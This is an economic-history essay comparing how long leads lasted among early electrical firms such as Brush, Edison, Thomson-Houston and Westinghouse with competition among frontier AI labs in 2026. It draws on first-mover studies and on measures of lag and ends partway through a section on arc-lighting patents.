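# How long technological leads lasted in early electrification, and what that implies for leading AI labs

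## Electric lighting firms from 1870 to 1912 and the AI labs of 2026

Early electrification is a well-documented case for studying how long technological leads last. Between about 1870 and 1912, electric light and power went from workshop demonstrations to an ordinary city service. One firm after another took the lead, first in generators, then in street lighting, indoor lamps and the transmission of power over distance. Competitors absorbed some of these leaders within about a dozen years, but the industry nevertheless consolidated into a few large companies. *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (Bright, 1949) describes a partnership between General Electric and Westinghouse that dominated the American lamp business for fifty years.

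Investors, governments and forecasters now ask whether one of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems will hold a lasting advantage, or whether all of them will keep losing their leads to imitation, legal disputes and the spread of knowledge. The outcome of that contest is still unknown, whereas the outcome of early electrification is known.

### How the equipment worked

A dynamo is a machine that turns the motion of a steam engine or water wheel into electric current. It works because a current flows in a wire when the wire moves across a magnetic field, an effect that Michael Faraday in London and Joseph Henry in Albany discovered independently in 1831. Hippolyte Pixii built a machine on this principle in France in 1832, with a horseshoe magnet spinning in front of two coils. But for decades afterwards, most experiments with electric light relied on chemical batteries,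 which cost too much for everyday use.

Bright credits three changes with making the dynamo practical. Builders replaced the permanent magnet with an electromagnet, a coil that becomes magnetic when current passes through it. Around 1867, several inventors, including Werner and Carl Wilhelm Siemens, proposed powering the electromagnet with part of the dynamo's own output. In the early 1870s, Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, wound the machine's main coil around an iron ring and got a steadier current from the same effort.

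Cheap electricity revived the arc lamp, which Humphry Davy had first demonstrated in principle in 1802. In an arc lamp, current crosses a small gap between two carbon rods, and the gas in the gap and the hot tips of the rods give off light. The rods burn away as the lamp runs, so most designs needed a mechanism to hold the gap steady. Arc lamps usually came in sizes from 500 to 3,000 candlepower, a unit that compares a lamp's brightness with that of a standard candle. That suited streets, factories and lighthouses well but was far too bright for a living room. Makers also tended to wire the lamps in series, on a single loop, so one failed lamp could darken all the others.

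In an incandescent lamp, current heats a thin thread, the filament, until it glows. The filament sits in a sealed glass bulb with the air pumped out, which keeps it from burning up. Thomas Edison's standard lamp gave about 16 candlepower. He connected the lamps in parallel, each on its own branch between two main wires, so that a customer could switch one off without affecting the others. The lamps were for houses and offices, and lighting these brought gas companies more than 90 percent of their revenue, according to Fleck (2009), in *The Building and Development of the American Electrical Manufacturing Industry*.

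At first most customers bought an isolated plant, a complete generator and lighting system for one building. A central station is a power plant that sells electricity to many customers over a shared network. The first in the United States opened in San Francisco in 1879 and ran arc lamps. Edison's Pearl Street station began powering incandescent lamps in lower Manhattan on September 4, 1882. Besides the lamps, Edison's group had to develop dynamos, underground mains, fuses, sockets and a meter. The copper in the mains was among the project's largest capital costs.

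Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows one way around a circuit. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, 120 times in the United States today (Rogers 1980, *The Development and Structure of the U.S. Electric Lamp Industry*). The choice between them mattered because wires waste some power as heat. The power a line delivers is the voltage (the electrical pressure) multiplied by the current (the rate of flow), or P = VI. The power it wastes is the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance, or I²R. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage therefore takes a tenth of the current, and the same wire wastes only a hundredth as much power. The supplier can then reach more distant customers or use thinner wire.

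A household lamp cannot run on a thousand volts, however, so a transformer near the customer has to lower the voltage again. It consists of two coils of wire wound on one iron core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a constantly changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second. The number of turns in each coil sets the voltages, so with 1,000 turns on the first coil and 100 on the second, 1,000 volts become about 100. Direct current produces a steady field, which drives no current in the second coil. In the 1880s a direct-current station therefore had to generate at roughly the voltage of its lamps and stand close to its customers, while an alternating-current station could be miles away.

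### The electrical firms and who absorbed whom

The first good dynamos came from Europe. Gramme lit his Paris workshop with arc lamps in 1873, apparently the first permanent electric installation for general lighting. That year Friedrich von Hefner-Alteneck devised a simpler winding for the Siemens brothers. Their German firm, Siemens & Halske, remained a leading maker throughout the period.

Americans contributed little before 1877 and then caught up quickly. Charles F. Brush, a University of Michigan graduate in the iron business, built a dynamo in 1876 and an arc lamp in 1877. His system had an automatic bypass around each lamp, which removed the worst defect of series wiring. The Telegraph Supply Company of Cleveland paid him a royalty for the exclusive right to make and sell the equipment. The Brush Electric Company succeeded it in 1880. Fleck reports that more than 5,000 Brush arc lights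 and dynamos were in operation by the end of 1880.

In 1878, two high-school teachers, Elihu Thomson and Edwin Houston, became interested in some Brush lamps in a Philadelphia store window. They then designed their own dynamo and lamp. Backers in Connecticut formed a company around the patents in 1880. After businessmen from Lynn, Massachusetts, took an interest, the Thomson-Houston Electric Company succeeded it in 1883. Its head, Charles A. Coffin, a former shoe manufacturer, expanded it largely by buying other firms, including Brush Electric for about $3 million in 1889.

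Edison developed a working incandescent lamp late in 1879. The Edison Electric Light Company held the patents, but its directors were reluctant to manufacture on a large scale, so Edison organized separate companies to make the lamps, dynamos and underground conduits. In 1889 a financial syndicate merged them into Edison General Electric, capitalized at $12 million. The financier Henry Villard and Werner Siemens controlled more than half of it. Edison kept a seat on the board and turned to other inventions.

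Edison's business took different courses in England and Germany. In England, Joseph Swan had put a carbon-filament lamp into production in 1880. The English Swan and Edison companies accused each other of infringing patents and settled the dispute by merging in 1883. Werner Siemens turned down a license for Germany, partly out of pride in his firm's reputation and partly because he believed the arc lamp would soon drive the incandescent lamp off the market. Emil Rathenau took the German rights instead and founded the German Edison Company in 1883. Siemens's firm, Siemens & Halske, nevertheless took an active part in controlling it. In 1887 the company ended its obligations to the Edison company in Paris and renamed itself Allgemeine Elektrizitäts-Gesellschaft (AEG).

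Two more firms entered the business with alternating current. Three engineers at Ganz & Company in Budapest, Charles Zipernowsky, Max Déri and Otto Bláthy, had a commercially usable transformer system by August 1884, according to Bright. In the United States, George Westinghouse, whose earlier business was railroad air brakes and signals, paid $50,000 for the American rights to a less practical transformer system by Lucien Gaulard and John Gibbs. William Stanley then developed a better version for Westinghouse, and it first went into operation in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in 1886. Westinghouse formed the Westinghouse Electric Company in January of that year.

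By 1891 three companies were much larger than the rest of the American industry. Fleck puts annual sales at about $10.9 million for Edison General Electric, $10.3 million for Thomson-Houston and $5 million for Westinghouse. The two largest merged on April 15, 1892, to form General Electric. Coffin became its president, and most of the senior managers came from Thomson-Houston. By 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse were the only important American manufacturers with a full line of electrical equipment other than telegraphs and telephones.

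| Firm | Start in electric light or power | Early specialty | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens & Halske (Germany) | About 1867 | Dynamos | Remained a separate company and a leader in Germany |
| Gramme (France) | Early 1870s | Dynamos | American makers formed a group around its patent in 1881, which soon fell apart |
| Brush Electric (Cleveland) | 1877, through Telegraph Supply | Arc lighting | Thomson-Houston bought it in 1889 |
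| Edison companies (New York and New Jersey) | 1880 | Incandescent lighting | Became Edison General Electric in 1889 and part of General Electric in 1892 |
| Swan (England) | 1880 | Incandescent lamps | Merged with Edison's English company in 1883 to form Edison & Swan |
| Thomson-Houston (Lynn) | 1880, as American Electric | Arc lighting | Bought Van Depoele (1888), Brush (1889), Excelsior (1890) and others; became part of General Electric in 1892 |
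| Westinghouse (Pittsburgh) | 1882, through Union Switch & Signal | Alternating current | Bought Consolidated Electric Light and United States Electric Lighting; stayed independent |
| AEG (Germany) | 1883, as German Edison | Incandescent lighting | Independent of the Edison interests from 1887 |
| Ganz (Budapest) | By 1884 | Transformers | Its alternating-current system found wide use in Europe |

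### The leading AI labs in December 2026

The labs' AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to produce text or code one small piece at a time. Training sets those numbers. The computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an existing text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months in data centers, and serving the finished model to customers takes additional computing power.

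A frontier lab is a company that trains models that perform at or near the best level of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest examples. OpenAI's latest model is GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, could already fill out online forms, update customer records, and install and test software by itself.

Anthropic released its current models, Fable and Mythos, on November 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access. In testing before release, the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens.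 Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) reports that this is 20 percent below the price of GPT-6 Astra and that there is a price war across the industry.

Google's current generation of models is Gemini 4. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared one version, Gemini 4 Neon, with its competitors on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. They considered Gemini 4 Neon a large improvement for Google but still overrated, and Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

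Who is ahead depends a good deal on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

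Meta also competes in AI, with a family of models called Muse Spark. The CODEW's blog post *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026) lists Muse Spark 1.3 beside new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released within three days in September.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and several of the strongest come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the top open-weight model for cybersecurity skills in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Since late 2025, Epoch has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, depending on the date and the skill.

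Forecasters care about such gaps partly because they give people time to prepare. Once an ability appears in an open-weight model, no company can withdraw it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A longer lead for the closed labs would give browser makers and other defenders more months to adapt. It would also leave control of the most capable systems with fewer companies.

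The other reason is that AI can help to build AI. If a lab's best model speeds up the lab's own research, a lead of a few months might widen and even become permanent. This is commonly called recursive self-improvement, and Kan and colleagues made it one of the eleven fields in their comparison. Followers also have ways to catch up. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete with the frontier through talent and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

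## What a lead is and what studies of first movers found

A company can lead its rivals in at least five ways: by making the original invention, building the first working model, selling the first product, reaching the best performance or winning the largest market share. Different companies often hold these positions, so a firm can lead in one sense but not in another.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), a study of new products, defined four positions a firm can hold in a product category. An inventor develops patents or important technologies in a new category, and a category can have many inventors. The product pioneer is the first firm to develop a working model or sample. The market pioneer is the first to sell. The early leader has the largest market share during the category's early growth.

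Their example is the mainframe computer. Many firms did research on computers during the Second World War and could count as inventors. The University of Pennsylvania was the product pioneer, because it developed ENIAC. Remington-Rand was the market pioneer, because it sold a Univac to the Census Bureau in 1951. That gave it a two-year lead over IBM, which made its first sale in 1953, to the government research facility at Los Alamos. By 1955, IBM dominated the market.

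Arc lighting had a similar history. Gramme and Brush were both ahead of Thomson-Houston, which nevertheless ended up owning Brush's company.

A technological lead is the time between one firm reaching a given product or level of performance and the next firm reaching it. Dominance means holding the largest share of a market, or controlling it, for many years, whether or not the firm invented the product. IBM dominated the mainframe market even though it wasn't the first to sell mainframes.

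### Measuring a lag at equal performance

A lag is a lead seen from the follower's side. For a level of performance *s*, it is

L(s) = t(follower reaches s) − t(leader reached s)

The result is a length of time. People often compare two products on a single date instead, which gives a gap in performance. One measure can grow while the other shrinks. Suppose two lamp makers, A and B, lengthen the life of their lamps as shown in these invented figures:

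| January of | Maker A's lamps last | Maker B's lamps last | Gap on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 200 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1882 | 400 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| 1883 | 800 hours | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| 1884 | 850 hours | 800 hours | 50 hours |

Maker A reached 200 hours in 1881 and B did so in 1882, a lag of one year. The lag was also one year at 400 and 800 hours. Someone who looked only at the gap in hours would have concluded in 1883 that B was falling far behind, and in 1884 that B had almost caught up. The gap shrank in 1884 because A's progress slowed.

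A one-year lead is worth a lot while the technology is improving quickly and much less once it levels off. A lamp that lasts 800 hours is much better for customers than one that lasts 400, but few buyers would pay much extra for 850 hours over 800.

Nobody can measure a lag until the follower reaches the same level. In January 1884 maker B had not yet reached 850 hours, and the lag at that level might have turned out to be a month or ten years. An average of completed lags leaves out every lead that no one has closed yet, so it tends to make leads look shorter than they are. The measured lead also depends on the choice of *s*. Lamp makers competed on price, current use and lamp life, and one firm could be ahead on life but behind on price.

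### How going first can help or hurt

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a firm gets from entering a new market early, such as higher profit, a larger market share or a better chance of survival. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, argue that early entry brings no benefit by itself. They advise suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a mechanism that could produce it, and they describe four such mechanisms.

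One advantage a pioneer can have is technology that it can keep to itself. Patents, secrecy or a learning curve may protect that technology. A learning curve means that a firm's costs fall as it gains experience in production. Patents work much better in some industries than in others. In 1984 Levin and colleagues found that lead time and learning curves were important in many industries and patents in relatively few.

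The pioneer may also take scarce resources before anyone else can, including raw materials, good locations and, potentially most important, a place in customers' minds. Switching costs help it keep customers, because a customer who has trained staff on one supplier's product, or bought software for it, needs a strong reason to change. Finally, some products have network effects: they become more valuable to each user as the number of users grows, so the firm with the most users attracts still more.

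Samsung's lead in memory chips comes closest to one that keeps renewing itself. Samsung was first to enter successive generations of chips, and at the start of each one it had a dominant share and little price competition. It reinvested the profits in being first again. But it had first needed a lot of outside money to build its technical abilities, and Lieberman and Montgomery point out that in such cases it is hard to separate the benefit of entering early from that of being more capable.

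Other mechanisms favor followers. A pioneer has to find out which technical approach works, teach customers what the product is for and sometimes build the infrastructure it needs. Followers benefit from much of this work without repeating it. Edwin Mansfield's studies in the 1980s found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and that in 60 percent of cases they succeeded within four years of its introduction. Details of new products and processes tended to leak within about a year, as employees changed jobs, researchers published papers, customers talked, and competitors took products apart or toured each other's plants.

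New technology can also make the pioneer's product obsolete. Digital Equipment Corporation was a highly successful pioneer in minicomputers but failed when personal computers arrived. Firms in that position often see the threat late or respond slowly because they have money tied up in existing plant or do not want to undercut products that still sell. Golder and Tellis add that some pioneers lack the means or the will to build a large business, which is easier for an established company with factories and a sales force.

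According to Lieberman and Montgomery, a pioneer is easiest to overtake when products improve rapidly and customers largely agree on which product is better. A firm can keep the customers who prefer its version when tastes differ, but if everyone wants the same thing, such as a brighter or cheaper lamp, a better product can take the whole market.

### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence for a pioneer advantage comes from the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy) database. Each participating business classified itself as one of the pioneers in its market, an early follower or a late entrant. Robinson and Fornell found in 1985 that among 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent. Robinson's later study of 1,209 industrial-goods businesses found averages of 29, 21 and 15 percent. Almost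 half of the pioneers in PIMS were market leaders.

Other data supported the same conclusion. Urban and colleagues, using a different commercial database, estimated in 1986 that the second brand in a market gets 71 percent of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58 percent. *Advertising Age* compared the leading brands in 25 product categories in 1923 with their positions in 1983 and found that 19 were still first.

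Golder and Tellis identified two biases that could produce such results even if pioneers had no advantage. The first is survivor bias. A survey of existing businesses misses every pioneer that failed. The second is self-report bias. An employee may not know who entered a market decades ago, and a company that now dominates its market may think of itself as the pioneer. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same category. The question encouraged this by asking whether the business was "one of the pioneers." According to a later MarketingProfs article based on a historical study of 66 markets, the true pioneer has often failed, leaving no one to contradict a later company's claim.

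### What the historical records found

To avoid both biases, Golder and Tellis used publications from the time when each market was developing. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. Their example of restaurant franchising shows why old sources help. Magazine articles from the 1960s described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of the business and its most fabulous success, whereas a modern reader would guess McDonald's.

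The main results come from 36 of the 50 categories, because the other 14, such as soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. Seventeen of the 36 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from the *Advertising Age* list of stable leaders, and seven had a famous pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The last two groups should have favored pioneers. A brand counted as a failure if it was no longer sold in the category under its original name.

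| | Pioneers in the PIMS surveys | Market pioneers in the historical study | Early leaders in the historical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not covered | 47 percent | 8 percent |
| Average market share | 29 percent | 10 percent | 28 percent |
| Leading the market at the time of the study | Almost half | 11 percent | 53 percent |

Survivor bias accounts for about half of the difference in share between the first two columns. The pioneers still in business had an average share of 19 percent, but they made up only 53 percent of all pioneers, so the average across all pioneers was about 10 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the difference mainly to companies that had wrongly called themselves pioneers. The early leaders in their own study had almost exactly the share that the surveys had reported for pioneers, which fits that explanation.

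Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the market pioneer. The delay was 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five years in later ones. There was enough information on the 16 later categories to measure how long the pioneer stayed ahead. The average was 12 years, but the median was only five because a few long leads raised the average. Pioneers of durable goods failed 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for pioneers of nondurable goods, probably because the technology of durable goods changes more.

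Only four pioneers still led their categories, and Golder and Tellis considered just one of them, Crisco shortening, a clear case of succeeding by being first. Another was Bell, which began selling telephones in 1877. It dominated the business only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, which it agreed to pay 20 percent of its revenues for 17 years.

The study's figures show that many pioneers lost their position, but not that waiting is the better strategy. Few early leaders failed, which is not surprising because an early leader is by definition a firm that had already won the largest share while the market was growing. A company can choose to enter a market first or to wait, but it cannot choose to be an early leader, and the study did not follow all the companies that waited and never succeeded.

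The study also measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that made a lot of money for five years and then closed would count as a failure. Boulding and Christen examined profit in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), using PIMS data. They found that pioneers were more profitable for about the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. The pioneers kept their advantage with customers but had higher costs than later entrants. This result relies on the PIMS database's loose definition of a pioneer.

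### Objections about survival and market boundaries

Robinson and Min (2002) questioned whether pioneers fail so often. They used the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a national buying guide that lists who makes what, to find industrial goods markets that began in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. They compared 167 market pioneers with 267 early followers, the next firm or firms to enter. After ten years, 66 percent of the pioneers were still in the market, and 48 percent of the early followers were.

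Part of that difference came from the time when the pioneer had no competitors. When Robinson and Min counted from the year the first follower arrived, the pioneers' advantage fell from 18 percentage points to seven. Followers did best if they entered about two years after the pioneer, late enough to learn from its mistakes but before it became entrenched. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. A survival rate of 66 percent over ten years is compatible with 53 percent over a lifetime, and Robinson and Min's method of finding markets missed those that started and quickly disappeared.

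A Purdue University dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, separated really new products from improved versions of old ones. In markets for improved products, 184 pioneers had significantly better survival rates than 298 early followers. In markets for really new products, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers. The early arc lamp and incandescent lamp would belong with the really new products.

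Agarwal and Bayus (2004), in *Creating and Surviving in New Industries*, reached a result between these positions. Firms that entered before the number of producers began to climb steeply survived more often than later entrants, but within that early group, being first made no difference. According to *Entry Timing Advantages*, research as a whole has also moved away from concentrating on the single first mover and now looks at the order of entry and at lead time.

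Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of where one market ends and another begins. Golder and Tellis classified Xerox as a late entrant because it entered in 1959, while 3M had been selling copying machines since 1950. Lieberman and Montgomery consider this wrong because they think Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. They also call Amazon the pioneer of internet retailing, while the MarketingProfs article cites Amazon as a company that was not the first internet bookseller.

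Golder and Tellis used broad categories because, if researchers can always divide a market further, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against a pioneer advantage. They also included some narrower categories, such as light beer and liquid detergent, and pioneers did no better in those. Buyers do make fine distinctions, however. Robinson and Min noted that the 1999 *Thomas Register* had separate headings for 128 types of lights.

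The early electrical firms are also hard to classify as pioneers or followers. Gramme and Brush had installed arc lamps before Edison, so he was not the pioneer of electric lighting. He and Swan developed incandescent lamps at nearly the same time, but Edison was clearly the first to run central stations for incandescent lighting in New York. Westinghouse entered the central-station business as a follower, yet it was a pioneer of alternating current in the United States. A count of how many electrical pioneers kept their position would depend heavily on which of these descriptions the researcher chose.

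Lieberman and Montgomery conclude from the research as a whole that pioneers fairly often have a larger market share, but that this advantage shrinks over time and generally matters less than price and advertising. The evidence on profit and survival is mixed. These findings support modest expectations for a firm that is first, but they give little help in predicting how long any particular lead will last.

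### Why a 33-year average does not fit electric lamps

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. It averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort concluded that competitors entered sooner because knowledge and skills had come to move more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and because markets had grown.

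Edison and Swan were both in the lamp business in 1880, and other rivals followed within a few years, although this finding, taken at face value, would give an electrical pioneer of the 1880s about three decades without competition. The choice of products probably explains part of the discrepancy. Gort had earlier helped assemble histories of 46 products. *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation* (Gort and Konakayama, 1978) used six of them, including television receivers and transistors, and *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) took 31 of its 33 products from the same 46. Neither selection includes electric lamps, dynamos or arc lights. The electrical goods on Agarwal's list are later ones, such as electric blankets and shavers.

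Only five of Agarwal's 33 products were introduced before 1920: phonograph records, combination locks, outboard motors, gyroscopes and electric blankets. The 2001 study may have used a somewhat different set, but if it was similar, its early average rests on so few cases that one or two products that went half a century without a competitor could raise it a great deal. Long leads had a similar but smaller effect in the historical study by Golder and Tellis, where the average period of leadership was more than twice the median.

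The dates are also uncertain. Agarwal took the year of introduction from the *Thomas Register*, a buying guide, and her date for paint is 1934, although people had been selling paint for hundreds of years. A listing there may show when the editors created a heading rather than when anyone first sold the product. The 2001 study goes back to 1887, more than 20 years before the earliest date on Agarwal's list, so it must have dated its oldest products another way or included different ones.

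It is also unclear what ends the waiting period. In Gort and Konakayama's scheme, a market's first stage is the time when its "original producers" have no competitors, and the second starts when net entry (firms entering minus firms leaving) takes off. Two or three companies that start at about the same time could all count as original producers, as Edison and Swan could for the incandescent lamp. If Agarwal and Gort followed this scheme, their waiting period ends when a wave of new firms arrives, and a single early rival might not end it.

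Competitors often had little to compete for at first, so a long wait before they entered does not necessarily mean that the product was hard to copy. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* argues that sales of a new product start low because the first versions are primitive, then rise sharply after new firms enter and improve it. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, report that this rise has taken from a few years to several decades. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household durables also had long gaps between development and launch, and that the products with the longest gaps took longest to reach their peak sales.

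Electric lighting was in a different position because people were already paying for light. Gas companies had shown how much households and offices would spend on it, so investors did not have to wait for Edison to prove there was a market. Two recent theoretical papers suggest why this would matter. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models firms that want to enter before their rivals but can also learn by watching someone else go first. In the model, the advantage shifts from the first mover to the second over time. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) studies a market with two firms in which the second to enter has lower costs. The second firm follows the first immediately only when demand is very high. Neither paper is about lighting, but strong existing demand for light would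 help to explain why so many companies entered at once.

Other nineteenth-century products also attracted competitors quickly. In the categories that Golder and Tellis studied, four firms started selling sewing machines in 1849, and Singer joined them in 1851. Hartford Rubber Works began selling tires in 1895, and Goodyear followed in 1898. The 33-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an electrical firm could expect to stay ahead.

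It also differs from a technological lag, because a competitor may be able to make an equally good product years before it sees any reason to sell one, or may enter the market with a much worse one. Mansfield's finding that most patented innovations had been duplicated within four years is closer to a measure of lag, although it comes from a much later period. For dynamos and lamps, the useful date is when a rival first operated equipment that performed comparably.

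## How quickly rivals copied dynamos, arc lights and lamps

Rivals of the early electrical leaders took between a few months and about four years to put comparable equipment into operation. The leaders' market positions lasted longer. Brush Electric stayed independent for about eight years after Elihu Thomson had a competing arc-lighting system. In 1891, eleven years after the first competing lamp appeared, the Edison companies still had more lamps in use than anyone else.

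| Technology | Leader's first commercial product | First effective rival | Interval | Change of market leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamos | Gramme's machine, about 1871 | Siemens's machine, 1872 or 1873 | One to two years | No clear date |
| Arc lighting | Brush's lamps in 1878 or his full system in 1879 | Thomson's system, end of 1881 | Two to four years | Thomson-Houston bought Brush in 1889 |
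| Incandescent lamps | Edison's lamps on the steamship *Columbia*, May 1880 | Maxim's lamps in New York, autumn 1880 | About five months | None by 1891 |

These dates are approximate, because inventors often showed a machine well before they sold it in quantity.

### Dynamos

A self-excited dynamo powers its own electromagnet and needs no battery or second machine to start it. Its iron stays slightly magnetic even when the machine is still. When the coil turns in this weak field, it produces a small current, which flows through the electromagnet and strengthens the field. The stronger field produces more current, and the cycle continues until extra current hardly strengthens the magnet.

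Several inventors arrived at this design within a few months of each other. Cornelius Varley and his son Samuel Alfred applied for a British patent in December 1866, according to *The History of Electrical Engineering*. The Science Museum Group's *Wheatstone's original dynamo electric machine* dates Charles Wheatstone's version to 1866. Carl Wilhelm Siemens credited the experiment to his brother Werner in *On the Conversion of Dynamical into Electrical Force*, which reached the Royal Society in London on February 4, 1867. Werner reported it to the Berlin Academy of Sciences early that year. According to the National MagLab's *Werner von Siemens*, he was the first to understand what it meant for society.

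Historians dispute how independent these inventors were. *The History of Electrical Engineering* argues that the Siemens brothers must have known a paper by Henry Wilde, who had used a small machine with permanent magnets to power the electromagnets of a larger one. Carl Wilhelm was a Fellow of the Royal Society, had a paper in the same volume of its *Proceedings* as Wilde's, and wrote to Werner regularly. This evidence is circumstantial, but Wilde's paper attracted a lot of attention in Britain and on the Continent, so the other inventors could have started from it too. People who have read the same paper may well take the next step at about the same time.

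Thinking of self-excitation early gave little advantage by itself. Bright lists four people who mentioned it between 1848 and 1865, with no effect on how anyone built dynamos. Samuel Alfred Varley's patents lapsed before they had any commercial value, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry.

Gramme's machine of the early 1870s was the first to produce power on a commercial scale, but its ring winding was a reinvention of one Antonio Pacinotti had devised in 1860. The Copper Development Association's *The Development of the Dynamo* dates Gramme's version to 1870, and he showed the machine to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1871. Within about two years, Hefner-Alteneck had a better winding for the Siemens brothers. In Gramme's ring, part of every turn of wire runs along the inside, where it crosses almost no magnetic field, so it adds resistance without adding voltage.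 Hefner-Alteneck wound the wire around the outside of a drum, so an equivalent machine needed only half as many turns.

American inventors soon designed their own dynamos, usually together with an arc lamp. William Wallace and Moses Farmer had one by 1875 and Brush by 1876, and a company formed in 1877 to sell the inventions of Edward Weston, an English immigrant. In 1881 the Edison, Brush and Weston companies and two others tried to use Gramme's 1871 patent to set uniform prices, limit lawsuits and keep out newcomers. Their joint company, Gramme Electrical, did not last long enough to do any of this.

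Edison obtained one of Wallace's dynamos in 1878 for his experiments and then set out to improve on it. The best arc-lighting dynamos he could get were only about 50 percent efficient, partly because current also heats the wire inside the dynamo. If R is the resistance of the lamps and mains, and r is the resistance inside the machine, then, ignoring friction and other losses,

efficiency = R / (R + r)

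A dynamo wastes half of its power when its internal resistance equals that of the external circuit, but only a tenth when its internal resistance is a ninth as large. Edison chose a low internal resistance, against the accepted principles of the time, and Bright puts his dynamo's efficiency at close to 90 percent. John Hopkinson, an English consulting engineer, improved the design further in 1883 and 1884.

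No maker's dynamo stayed the best for more than a few years. It is harder to say who sold the most at any given time, since customers usually bought a dynamo as part of a complete lighting system.

### Arc lighting

The first arc light to become popular was the electric candle of Paul Jablochkoff, a Russian army officer. It had two parallel carbon rods with a material between them that burned away as they did, so it needed no mechanism to hold the gap steady. It caused great excitement in France and England in 1877 and 1878. But the candle was noisy and expensive, it wasted much of its light upward, and nobody could relight it once it went out. More economical lamps of the older type soon replaced it in most places.

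Brush succeeded with a simple, reliable lamp. An electromagnet and a clutch moved the carbons, whereas earlier lamps had often used clockwork. A second set of carbons let the lamp burn all night. In 1878 his lamps were in the window of a Philadelphia department store, and in April 1879 they lit a park in Cleveland. Fleck dates Brush's first full system to 1879. By the end of 1880, Brush lamps also lit part of Broadway in New York.

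It is unclear how many lamps Brush had sold by then. Fleck reports more than 5,000 lights and dynamos in operation at the end of 1880, but Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* gives only 2,264 lights in the United States that year. Exports, or counts made at different times of the year, may explain the difference. The dynamos in Fleck's figure cannot explain much of it, because each one ran many lamps.

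Brush's shop-window display got Thomson and Houston interested in arc lighting, and they became his most dangerous competitors. They made a few small installations before 1880. By the end of 1881 Thomson believed he had the best arc-lighting system on the market, and an award at the London Inventions Exhibition in 1885 gives his opinion some support. He may have matched Brush's performance earlier, so the lag could be shorter than the two to four years in the table.

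Thomson-Houston took longer to catch up in sales. Carlson (1995), in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm*, reports that the company had 365 arc lamps in use at the start of 1883, 2,478 in 1884 and 5,867 in 1885. It therefore passed Brush's 1880 level in 1884 by Shiman's figure and in 1885 by Fleck's, about four years after Brush did on either count. It then grew to 39,936 lamps in 1888 and 100,293 in 1892.

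### Why Thomson-Houston overtook Brush

Brush had no patent that could keep others out of arc lighting. The two basic parts of the system, the arc and the dynamo, were already well known, so inventors could patent only improvements to them. Brush Electric sued the United States Electric Lighting Company in 1880 over two of its own patents and lost in 1884. It withdrew one patent during the trial, and the court declared the other invalid.
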